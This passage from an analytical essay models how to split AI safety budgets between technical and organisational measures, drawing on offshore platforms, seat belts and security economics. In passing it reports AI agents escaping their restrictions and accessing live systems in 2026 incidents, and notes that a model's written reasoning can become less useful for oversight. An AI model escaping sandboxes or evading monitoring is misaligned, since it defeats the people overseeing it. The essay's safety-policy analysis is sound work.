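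Technical measures can also help by selecting which actions a person reviews. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands, including ten dangerous ones spread evenly among them. At the rates Hyrax reports, a reviewer who checks all 500 would stop about 0.6 of the ten on average. If a filter selected 50 commands, including eight of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer stayed as alert as at the start of a session, they would stop about 1.4. That is more than twice as many for a tenth of the effort, but still a poor result without other safeguards.

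These studies test individual computer users. They don't measure whether outside audits, safety frameworks or a better culture at AI companies prevent harm, and there is too little workplace evidence on audits and culture to give an estimate. A safety framework that requires a company to stop a dangerous launch reduces risk only if the company recognises the danger and stops the launch. Outsiders judging such a framework would need to know how often it had changed a decision, how often managers had granted exceptions, and what happened after each.

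## How should a fixed safety budget be divided?

Each unit of a safety budget should go wherever it removes the most risk. As spending on one measure grows, its marginal return usually falls, until the next unit would remove more risk elsewhere. At the best split, the last unit spent on each funded measure removes the same amount of risk, because otherwise moving money from a measure with a lower marginal return to one with a higher return would reduce risk at no extra cost. A measure should get nothing if its first unit would remove less risk than that amount.

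Falling returns on technical work are therefore a reason to move money only if an organisational measure would now return more. Whether and when that happens depends on how the two kinds of measure combine.

The comparison has to be between particular measures, because a comparison of broad categories can miss the best one. Savage (2021), in *Economics of Transportation Safety*, describes a grid that sorts the factors in road crashes into nine groups: the driver, the vehicle and the highway, each before, during and after the crash. He calls better emergency response an often underestimated way to improve safety. Comparing only driver training with safer cars would leave it out.

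The rule also needs care when a measure does little until it reaches a certain size. Suppose the first unit spent on a review team removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, because one person can't read everything, and the second removes 5 points. Someone who compared single units would keep choosing a filter that removes 1 point per unit, and would miss the 5.5 points that two units spent on the team would remove. Budget-holders should compare such measures as whole packages.

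### Separate risks that add

Take the earlier example of a system with 10 percentage points of risk, 8 from technical causes and 2 from organisational ones, and suppose that money can now reduce either part. If *T* is the number of units spent on technical measures and *O* the number spent on organisational ones, the total risk in per cent is

*R* = 8e^(−*T*) + 2e^(−*O*).

Each unit removes about 63% of the remaining risk in the part it goes to. The marginal return on technical work is 8e^(−*T*), which is also the remaining technical risk, and the marginal return on organisational work is 2e^(−*O*). These are equal when *T* exceeds *O* by ln 4, or about 1.39. The table shows the results of different splits of a 4-unit budget.

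| Split | Technical units | Organisational units | Technical risk left | Organisational risk left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical | 4 | 0 | 0.15% | 2.00% | 2.15% |
| Best | 2.69 | 1.31 | 0.54% | 0.54% | 1.08% |
| Even | 2 | 2 | 1.08% | 0.27% | 1.35% |
| All organisational | 0 | 4 | 8.00% | 0.04% | 8.04% |

The first 1.39 units of the budget should all go to technical work, even though its marginal return falls from 8 points per unit to 2 over that range. Every further unit should be split equally between technical and organisational measures.

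The argument for moving money is correct for a company that has already passed this point. If it has spent 2 units on technical measures and none on organisational ones, the technical return has fallen to 1.08 points per unit, while the organisational return is still 2. The next 0.61 units should all go to organisational work, even though technical causes made up 80% of the risk at the start.

A weaker measure shouldn't always get less money. If organisational spending were half as effective, so that the second term became 2e^(−*O*/2), the best split would hardly change, at 2.72 technical and 1.28 organisational units. Each organisational unit would remove a smaller share of the organisational risk, but more of that risk would be left to remove, and in this example the two effects nearly cancel. If organisational spending were only a tenth as effective, the best amount would fall to 0.28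 units.

### Successive barriers that multiply

Separate barriers combine differently when harm requires all of them to fail. If technical spending makes dangerous attempts rarer and organisational spending makes staff more likely to stop the ones that occur, the risk is

*R* = *R*₀ · e^(−*aT*) · e^(−*bO*),

where *R*₀ is the starting risk and *a* and *b* measure how effective each kind of spending is. The marginal return is *aR* on technical work and *bR* on organisational work. Both fall as the risk falls, but their ratio never changes, so the whole budget should go to the more effective one.

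With a starting risk of 10%, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8, spending all 4 units on technical work leaves a risk of 0.18%. An even split leaves 0.27%, and spending everything on organisational work leaves 0.41%. When all 4 units go to technical work, its marginal return falls by 98%, from 10 percentage points per unit to 0.18. That is still higher than the return on organisational work, which the lower risk has reduced to 0.15. Moving money to organisational work because of the 98% fall would therefore leave more risk.

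This all-or-nothing answer depends on each unit removing a constant proportion of the remaining risk. If later units remove smaller proportions, a power law may fit better:

*R* = *R*₀ / ((1 + *T*)^*a* · (1 + *O*)^*b*).

With the same values of *a* and *b*, the best split is now 2.33 technical units and 1.67 organisational ones, which leaves 1.37%. An even split does almost as well, leaving 1.38%, while spending everything on technical work leaves 2%. So for successive barriers, falling proportional returns, unlike falling absolute returns, are a reason to share the budget.

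Both formulas assume that the barriers fail independently. If the barriers share a cause of failure, removing it may be a better use of the budget than strengthening either one.

### A weakest link

Some measures are useless alone. A monitor prevents harm only if somebody acts on its alarms, and staff can act only on alarms they receive. If the monitor catches a proportion *m* of dangerous actions and staff stop a proportion *s* of those, together they prevent

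*m* × *s*

of them. OpenAI's alarm of 27 June was of little use, for example, because the test continued.

Suppose that spending *T* units on the monitor makes *m* equal to 1 − e^(−*T*), and spending *O* units on its staff makes *s* equal to 1 − e^(−*O*). A budget of 4 units then prevents 75% of the harm if it is split equally, 60% if the monitor gets 3 units, and none if the monitor gets all 4. Spending on either the monitor or its staff raises the return on the other, whereas spending on one of several successive barriers lowers the return on the others. The monitor and its staff should therefore improve together.

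The shortage can be on the technical side too. *Organization Factors in the Quality and Reliability of Marine Systems* (Roberts and Bea, 1995) examines the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez, which ran aground in Alaska. The oil consortium Alyeska had, under protest, given the state a plan for a 200,000-barrel spill. But to save money, it had let the clean-up equipment needed to carry out that plan deteriorate.

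The same case shows why real systems rarely fit one formula. Roberts and Bea write that marine accidents often need several causes at once, none enough alone, which is how successive barriers fail. The US Coast Guard had downgraded its radar and stopped tracking ships as far out as before. Radar and the people who watch it are a weakest-link system, but together they act as a further barrier behind the ship's own crew.

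A budget-holder can choose between the models by asking what would happen if the organisational measure failed completely. If the technical safeguard would still stop the harm, the two are successive barriers. If the safeguard would then achieve nothing, the weakest-link model applies. If the harm would arrive by a route the safeguard doesn't cover, the risks add.

### Better design review or more steel?

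The best-known comparison of an organisational measure with a technical one comes from offshore oil. In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety*, Paté-Cornell (1990) studied jacket platforms, which stand on a steel frame fixed to the seabed. She estimated that better design review could make the platforms substantially more reliable, for about a hundredth of what it would cost to do so by adding steel.

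Engineers usually calculated the risk to a platform by comparing its strength with the waves and other loads it might face, assuming the builders had followed a correct design. In *Management Errors and System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell and Bea (1992) found that loads far above the design level accounted for only about 5% of the probability of failure. Most of the rest involved mistakes in design, construction or operation. A reviewer who finds a mistake can direct money to the part that needs it, whereas adding steel strengthens every part of the platform, including those already sound.

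Bea sets out the calculation in the Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability of Marine Structures* (1994). It starts by assuming that designers make an error in 10% of foundations, 7% of jackets and 3% of decks. Some are gross errors, such as a slip or missing information, which everyone would recognise as mistakes once they saw them. Others are errors of judgement, in which the designer misreads uncertain evidence or takes a risk that the company would not want. Errors of judgement make up 80% of errors in foundations, because soil varies so much, but only 20% of those in decks. A fifth of errors of either kind are serious.

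The lead engineer, the engineering manager and the constructor then each have a chance to notice the error. Even if one of them does, it may not be corrected, because the designer may defend a judgement and the company may not want to delay the project. The table combines the three reviewers' chances.

| Type of error | At least one reviewer notices it | Chance of correction once noticed | Overall chance of correction |
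|---|---|---|---|
| Serious gross error | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| Minor gross error | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Serious error of judgement | 64% | 60% | 38% |
| Minor error of judgement | 34% | 20% | 7% |

An error must be noticed before it can be corrected, so the weaker of these two steps limits how many errors get fixed. Reviewers who noticed every minor error of judgement would raise the chance that such an error is corrected from 7% to 20%. The company could achieve the same result with its present reviewers by correcting 60% of the errors they already notice. For these errors, hiring sharper reviewers would help much less than giving the existing ones more authority, unless the company did both.

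The last step is to estimate how each remaining error affects the chance of failure. A foundation with no design error has a 3.5 in 100,000 chance of failing each year. A minor error makes failure ten times as likely and a serious one makes it a thousand times as likely, so the 1% of foundations that still have a serious error after review account for 86% of foundation failures. Bea then supposes that an independent certifying body improves the review enough to roughly halve the number of serious errors in foundations. The last column below shows the case where all design errors are removed but errors in construction and operation remain.

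| Expected failures a year per 10,000 platforms | Ordinary review | Better review | No design errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 4.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Jacket | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Deck | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
| Total | 20.8 | 17.2 | 13.4 |

Bea reports an overall reduction of 22% from a starting total of 22 failures. But his figures for the three parts add up to only 20.8, which makes the reduction 17%.

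The organisational measure in this model also has diminishing returns. Even perfect design review could prevent only 7.4 of the 20.8 failures, and the better review already prevents 3.6 of them. A second improvement could prevent at most 3.8 more, and would probably cost more than the first. Paté-Cornell's hundredfold ratio applies to one improvement, so it doesn't show that every later unit of the budget should go to review.

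Most of the remaining failures would start in the deck, usually after fires or mistakes in operation. Bea suggests redesigning the deck so that fires can't spread, and he expects major gains from this. This engineering control may well be the next thing to buy after better review. The study therefore supports review over extra steel, but doesn't establish that organisational measures are better than technical ones in general. *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, on lessons from the Piper Alpha disaster, uses the same kind of analysis to assess whether fire-safety measures are worth their cost.

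### How far the platform result carries

Bea calls many of his values illustrative, and they come from expert opinion informed by data on past failures. Specialists at a 1991 international workshop named lack of data as a main obstacle to this kind of work, according to the proceedings, *Reliability of Offshore Operations* (1992), published by the US standards institute NIST. They advised treating the results as notional rather than as real accident frequencies. Norwegian companies used such analyses to compare designs and didn't rely on them to prove that a platform was safe. The editor of the proceedings saw signs that uncertainty in the probabilities can matter to safety decisions, although some practitioners believed it makes little difference.

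Because the difference is hundredfold, better review would still reduce risk about ten times as cheaply as steel even if Paté-Cornell overestimated its benefit tenfold. Mistakes in the structure of the model are more worrying. The model treats errors in design, construction and operation as independent, although a company under pressure may hurry all three. It also assumes that a successful correction makes the platform as good as one that never had an error, and that a failed correction does no harm.

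The assumption about corrections fits AI models poorly, because retraining a model to remove one fault can create others. Reviewers can also check a platform's design against established engineering, but nobody can tell how a trained model will behave by reading its internal numbers. An AI developer may need to repeat its review every few months, whereas a company reviews a platform's design once and then uses it for decades. Attackers also search for an AI model's weakest point, which waves don't do to a platform.

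The result is more likely to apply to tasks that resemble the original one. A second engineer who checks a sandbox's network connections before a test, or checks that the test's instructions forbid attacks on outside systems, is looking for definite mistakes at a stage when correcting them costs little. These reviews might also be far cheaper than the alternatives, but a developer would have to measure how many mistakes they catch before assuming a hundred-to-one ratio.

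### How large should the budget be?

The rule for splitting a budget can also help to set its size. Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked in 2002 how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. In the notation that *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains, *v* is the probability of a breach without further spending and *L* is the loss it would cause, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending an amount *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit is

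[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] · *L* − *z*.

The firm should keep spending on safety until the last dollar avoids one dollar of expected loss. This applies the equal-return rule to the choice between safety and the firm's other uses of money.

Gordon and Loeb then made a more surprising claim. For two broad families of curve,

*S* = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S* = *v*^(*αz* + 1),

where *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is, the best amount is never more than *vL*/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. The table applies the second family to an expected loss of $1 million.

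| Loss that the first dollar avoids | Best amount to spend | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| $1.50 | $270,000 | $667,000 |
| $2.72 | $368,000 | $368,000 |
| $10 | $230,000 | $100,000 |
| $100 | $46,000 | $10,000 |

A weak measure isn't worth buying, and a very effective one leaves little loss to prevent after a small amount of spending. Optimal spending is therefore highest for measures of intermediate effectiveness, where it reaches 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

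The limit holds whenever proportional returns stay constant or fall. To see why, let *x* be the share of the original vulnerability that remains at the best level of spending. The expected loss is then *xvL*, and the last dollar avoids one dollar of it, a proportion of 1/(*xvL*). If every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, then ln(1/*x*) is at least *z*/(*xvL*), and so

*z* ≤ *vL* · *x* ln(1/*x*).

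The largest value that *x* ln(1/*x*) can take is 1/e, at *x* = 1/e, which gives the limit.

The limit can fail when proportional returns rise. If a $900,000 system would prevent an entire expected loss of $1 million and anything cheaper would prevent none of it, the firm should spend 90% of the expected loss. Mathematicians have also found smooth curves that satisfy Gordon and Loeb's stated assumptions but require spending half the expected loss. If the smoothness assumption is relaxed slightly, other curves require spending close to all of it. Willemson argues in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the original assumptions also lack a condition on how remaining vulnerability depends on starting vulnerability. Without one, the same spending could leave a system that was badly protected safer than one that was well protected.

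Gordon and Loeb also conclude that a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable data. In their second family of curves, spending enough that *αz* = 1 squares the vulnerability. That lowers a 50% chance of a breach to 25% and a 10% chance to 1%, but a 99% chance only to 98%. The most dangerous part of an organisation may likewise be a poor place to spend more, if nothing affordable would make it much safer. Closing it down could be better than protecting it.

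The 1/e limit is easy to misuse as a reason to spend little. Farrow (2016) explains in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* that *L* is the loss to the firm itself. If a breach has a 10% probability and would cost the firm $10 million and other people $90 million, the limit is about $368,000 for the firm and $3.68 million for society. Savage describes the same problem in transport, where companies spend too little on safety partly because other people receive some of the benefit. The Gordon and Loeb model also leaves out attackers who respond to defences. In models where the attacker also chooses how much to invest, the defender's best investment is often substantially higher.

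### When nobody knows the returns

All these calculations depend on knowing the curves, which no real budget-holder does. Savage writes that working out the best level of safety for one kind of transport "may be practically impossible". He recommends looking instead for reasons people spend too little on safety, such as harm that falls on others, and correcting those.

A rough estimate can still be good enough. In the model of separate risks, moving half a unit, an eighth of the budget, away from the best split raises the risk only from 1.08% to 1.22%. Getting the original shares badly wrong raises it more. If each part of the risk was really 5 points, a manager who thought they were 8 and 2 would end up with a risk of 1.69%, instead of 1.35% with the best split.

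A wrong guess can add much more risk when the measures are successive barriers. Suppose one kind of spending has an effectiveness of 1 and the other 0.4, but nobody knows which is which. Starting from a 10% risk, putting all 4 units on one of them leaves 0.18% if the guess is right and 2.02% if it is wrong, an average of 1.10%. An even split leaves 0.61% either way. The money should therefore be divided equally unless the more effective kind is known, in which case that kind should get all of it.

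It may be better still to find out which measure is more effective. A trial that settled this would be worth up to 1.2 of the 4 units, even if it prevented no harm itself, because the remaining 2.8 units would then reduce the risk to the same 0.61%. Few trials are so conclusive, but the example shows that spending a few per cent of a budget on measurement can easily be worthwhile.

A small trial has to measure something that happens often. A company could plant the 430 or so mistakes per group needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing reviewers who miss 5% of them from reviewers who miss 10%. Real disasters are much rarer. To have the same chance of detecting the 17% fall in platform failures, a study would need about 230,000 platform-years in each of two groups. The Gulf of Mexico had about 3,700 platforms, according to the proceedings of the 1991 workshop. If half of them had adopted the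 better review, the comparison would have taken more than a century.

Some measures also take longer than others to start working. Suppose a system has a 1% risk of disaster each year. A new review procedure halves this at once, while a new containment system cuts it by 80% but takes two years to build. Over three years, the total risk is about 1.5% with the procedure and 2.2% with the containment system. Over ten years, the figures are 5% and 3.6%. The containment system becomes the better choice if the danger lasts a little over five years, so the decision depends partly on how long the danger is expected to last. Organisations may also neglect slow measures for the worse reason that the costs come now, while the benefits are uncertain and come later. Savage gives this as one cause of too little spending on safety.

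Relying on accident counts can even lead to the wrong purchase when the outcomes at stake are the rarest and worst ones. Suppose $1 million a year could either prevent 50 minor incidents that cost $20,000 each or lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 50,000. The first option saves $1 million a year, and everyone can see the incidents stop. The second saves $2 million a year on average, but the accident records will almost certainly look the same with or without it. If the disaster is also irreversible, its average cost understates how much people should pay to avoid it.

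Bea's method partly avoids this problem by dividing a rare failure into steps that are common enough to study. A company that sees few disasters can still plant errors in practice designs and count how many each reviewer notices. Combining the steps still requires an assumption about how their failures are related. In the platform model, all three reviewers miss 3.3% of serious gross errors if they miss them independently. If they struggle with the same difficult cases, they could all miss as many as 20%, and testing each reviewer on a separate set of errors would not reveal the difference.

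## What does this mean for AI companies, governments and funders?

People may take more risks when a safeguard makes them feel protected, as when some Norwegian train drivers began to rely on automatic braking. Economists call this risk compensation. It can cancel some or all of a safeguard's benefit, but budget calculations usually leave it out.

### Seat belts and careless driving

The best-known claim of this kind concerns the first US car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other devices from 1966. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) found signs that drivers took more risks afterwards. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that accidents became more frequent but less harmful, so the number of drivers killed did not change. He now calls the study "primitive", but says his critics accept the theory and dispute only the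 size of the effect.

Later studies mostly found less risk compensation. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav) examined deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who would be in more danger if wearing seat belts made drivers less careful. Using US data from 1983 to 1997, it found that wider belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among people outside them. It estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with a government estimate of 5,536. A safeguard can therefore fall short of official predictions even when there is no clear sign of risk compensation.

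Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips, although they had no data on speed. Their sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and at most about a third of the cars had airbags. The 20% fall in injuries that engineers had predicted would therefore have meant roughly one fewer such accident, a difference too small for the study to detect.

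### How developers might spend a safety gain

AI developers may have more reason than drivers to trade safety for speed, because they have rivals and because much of the harm would fall on other people. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models this competition, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the model. If researchers found a way to make AI systems safer at every level of performance and shared it with all developers, each developer could keep its performance the same and accept less risk, or build a more capable system at the old level of risk. A developer that holds back while its rivals build more capable systems may lose the market. In the model, competition can cancel out the entire safety gain.

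Safety improvements still reduce risk if developers are already near the highest performance they can afford, because they then have little to gain by taking more risk. A small improvement may therefore achieve nothing, while one large enough to bring developers to this limit reduces risk. In the model, safety improvements can even increase total risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks are unlikely to hold.

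*Notes on risk compensation* shows that the problem doesn't require rivals. Let *S* be the amount of safety work, *C* the capability of the system that a developer deploys, and *k* the value it places on a world without the system, with a catastrophe counted as zero. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), the developer's expected benefit is

e^(−*C*/*S*) · (*C* + *k*).

This is largest when *C* = *S* − *k*, so more safety work leads the developer to deploy a more capable system. The table gives the resulting chance of catastrophe when *k* = 1.

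| Amount of safety work | Capability stays at 1 | Developer chooses capability freely | Developer can't go above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 22% | 53% | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 59% | 26% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 62% | 7% |

In the third column, better safeguards make catastrophe more likely, because they make it worthwhile to deploy systems that would otherwise be too dangerous. Aviation resembles the last column. Nobody would have flown regularly in aircraft as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements probably led to more crashes. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly, and further safety work reduced the danger.

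The formula is one simple choice among many, and nobody has measured which column best describes AI. Leading developers still expect large gains from more capable models, which suggests they are not close to a natural limit. A law or agreement that limited capability or speed could create such a limit. This organisational measure would raise the return on technical work, just as staff who respond to alarms raise the return on a monitor.

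*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices earned more and moved them ahead faster, but made a setback more likely if they won or tied. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A game is weak evidence about companies, though the players bore the risk themselves, whereas a company would share it with everyone else.

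### When cheaper safety gets used

Making safeguards less burdensome can also lead developers to use more of them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that takes the risks seriously but can't risk falling far behind a rival. Suppose it will accept a slowdown of at most 10%. If each of two monitors slows its work by 6%, it can use only one. If researchers reduce the slowdown from each monitor to 4%, it can use both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this kind of research and points out that some design choices improve both safety and performance. Its example is written reasoning, which makes models more capable and easier to oversee, although GPT-6 Astra has since shown that the oversight benefit can fade.

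The argument is weaker if a company adopts safeguards mainly to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. It will then choose whatever reassures them at the lowest cost, which may not be what reduces risk most. For such companies, Redwood Research suggests concentrating on measures that outsiders can check and that still work when the company isn't trying very hard. This favours technical work that makes auditing easier, such as monitors that an outside team can attack and score.

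### Could fewer incidents lead to less caution?

After the Hugging Face breach, some AI safety advocates argued that safety work can remove useful warnings. On this view, visible incidents alarm companies and governments into doing more, but the effort fades once incidents become rarer. Managers' insistence on the rules faded in the same way in Lyneis and Madnick's simulation. If the advocates are right, a donor who pays to prevent today's incidents may only replace work that companies or governments would have done after the next one. The donation could even do harm if it prevented a serious but recoverable incident that would have led to a treaty before AI systems became too powerful to control.

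Events in 2026 partly support this. Within two months of OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, the company had called for mandatory national safety rules and California had passed laws on independent AI audits. But the argument depends on incidents staying small enough to recover from, which nobody can guarantee, and the victims of an incident haven't agreed to be harmed as a warning to others. Weaker safeguards might also produce many minor incidents that companies fix quietly, so that no large public warning comes.

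Publishing near misses would provide much of the warning that a real breach does, without the harm. OpenAI's staff noticed agents escaping their restrictions in May and June, but the public learned of it only after the July attack. If companies had to report blocked attempts, a better sandbox could contain the danger without hiding it. Mandatory reporting would probably cost much less than the safeguards themselves, although the reports might draw less attention than a real breach.

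### What companies changed in 2026

After its own breaches, Anthropic strengthened both technical and organisational measures. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the company blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and gave fewer staff permanent access to its models' internal numbers. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now use sandboxes without internet access by default, check the isolation before every test and monitor the models throughout. Anthropic also said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents this reassignment as part of the plans the company announced on 31 August, while eSecurity Planet places it in an earlier security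 push.

Moving the engineers was a management decision, but much of their later work was probably technical. The figure therefore shows that Anthropic increased its safety effort, not that it favoured organisational measures. It also can't be used to calculate a marginal return, because Anthropic gave no cost for the move and no estimate of how much risk it removed.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic left an existing safeguard unused in places. Its filters, which stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Better filters would not have helped with those conversations, but a routine check of where the filters were running might have found the gap within days. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report that it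 publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Regular reporting made the failure public, but only after it had ended.

These reports are part of a policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The new version also relies on the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Semafor reported at the time that the rewrite dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic justified the change by citing competition, and would no longer pause alone without a significant lead. The rewrite therefore replaced a commitment that might have slowed the company with one that makes the company easier to observe.

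Both leading companies nevertheless paused some work later in the year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and stopping its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and, the Associated Press reported, training of its latest models in September. The companies were responding to particular incidents, and the pauses didn't stop new releases for long. According to the blogger Zvi's *AI #195*, by November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and was selling shares to the public.

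Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company instead of testing a finished model for a few days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. By December OpenAI had announced that it would allow "at least some form" of them, in Zvi's words (*AI #197*). The evaluators' value will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish, since narrow terms limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

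No public figures show how either company divides its safety spending between technical and organisational work. The closest is Kwon's figure for the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to alignment, but it excludes staff, security and audits.

### Law, voluntary promises and enforcement

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues noted that most risk management was still voluntary. Governments have since made some of it compulsory. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires both technical and organisational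 measures but lets companies decide how to divide money between them. In the United States, Illinois also has an audit law.

The US government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In his economic model, audits can lower risk by increasing safety effort, but they don't change how much each company gains from speeding up.

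Stronger enforcement can make the same technical safety measure more effective. Cohen and Einav found that seat belt laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points if police could fine drivers only after stopping them for another offence, and by about 22 points if police could stop them just for not wearing a belt. Required audits backed by penalties could likewise achieve more than voluntary ones, though only if the auditors know what to look for.

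The US government may soon learn more about AI incidents. Its new Super Intelligence Force first met in October and assigned an official to set up ways to report them, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Congress could go further after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both houses. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects President Trump to be the main obstacle to a strong AI law, since overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. The last two are organisational measures that would make it harder for a company to keep warnings to itself.

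Critics see a conflict of interest when leading developers call for regulation. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the developers' concerns are genuine, but notes that cheaper rivals threaten their business. An audit that costs $5 million is trivial for a company with revenues of $50 billion but may ruin one with revenues of $10 million. Governments could reduce the burden on smaller firms by applying the rules only to the most capable models or by paying for those firms' audits.

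*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety if those developers are only slightly more careful than their competitors. The money may help them race faster, so governments would do better to pay for specific safety measures that they can verify.

### What should funders pay for?

Charitable funders face a further complication, because companies may already intend to do the work that a grant would pay for. If a grant removes *r* units of risk for each dollar and displaces a proportion *c* of work that someone else would have done equally well, its real return is

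(1 − *c*) · *r*.

As an invented example, suppose research on monitors removes 5 units of risk per dollar, but companies would have paid for 80% of it anyway. A funder's real return is then 1 unit per dollar. If policy work removes only 2 units per dollar, but just 10% of it would have been funded anyway, the funder's return is 1.8. A funder and a company can therefore reasonably choose different measures even if they agree about what each one achieves.

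Companies have a commercial interest in preventing lawsuits, scandals and broken products, so displacement is probably greatest for safeguards that help with these. It should be smaller for research with no early use in products, independent tests of companies' claims, and ways to verify a treaty. Two of these three are largely technical, so this isn't a general argument for organisational work. *Notes on risk compensation* also distinguishes displacement from risk compensation. If a company cuts its own safety work in response to a grant and then deploys a more capable model, it reduces the grant's value in both ways.

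Policy work can provoke opposition, which also lowers its return. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from investors and an OpenAI executive. But by October 2026 it had reported a quarter without new donations, and Hashim and Irwin describe funds that favour AI safety as a major force in the elections. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports the same trend. Neither the donations nor the election results show how much a dollar of campaigning reduces risk.

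No one appears to have published a figure for how the main funders together divide their money between technical and governance work. Even a complete list of grants would need careful sorting, because one funder might count a project to build tamper-proof monitoring for AI chips as technical research while another counts it as governance. Funders could make comparison easier by publishing what each grant was meant to change, what it cost and whether the change happened.

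### More technical work, better organisations or more time?

Those who want more technical work generally believe that large improvements are still available and that developers will use them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes this view when it recommends making safe designs perform better. Recent gains in resistance to jailbreaks support the first belief. It is less certain whether developers will keep the gains as extra safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the AI race may be incompatible with safety.

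Advocates of organisational work expect low returns from improving components while the surrounding organisation stays the same. Kroll and colleagues argue that companies often know about hazards before a disaster and fail to act on them. Their remedies include senior safety roles and serious reviews of near misses. Robinson's criticism of OpenAI rests on a similar view. But Kroll and colleagues also warn against audits and documentation that nobody has shown to reduce risk, so their argument doesn't justify moving money to a measure just because it is organisational. They support their argument with past disasters and don't estimate what each reform would achieve.

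A third group wants more time. Amodei has argued for slowing the development of more capable models so that researchers can spend a year or two on alignment, testing and learning how models work inside. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and that the government cap it, for example at a 1% a month chance of existential catastrophe. A slowdown is an organisational measure, but most of its benefit would come from the technical work done during it, so people who want one must believe that technical research still has good returns.

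*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on this. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model about 57-fold, or nearly six halvings, to stay under a ceiling close to that 1%. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. This is feasible because development can take up to 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

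In the model, time is also more valuable than extra computing power. At the usual 5% share of computing power, safety research halves the danger about every eight months. Using all of it, 20 times as much, makes research only 2.7 times as fast. Returns on computing power therefore fall steeply, while each extra month at a given share removes the same proportion of the remaining danger. This is an assumption, but it explains why someone could think that safety research has sharply diminishing returns to money and still favour a slowdown.

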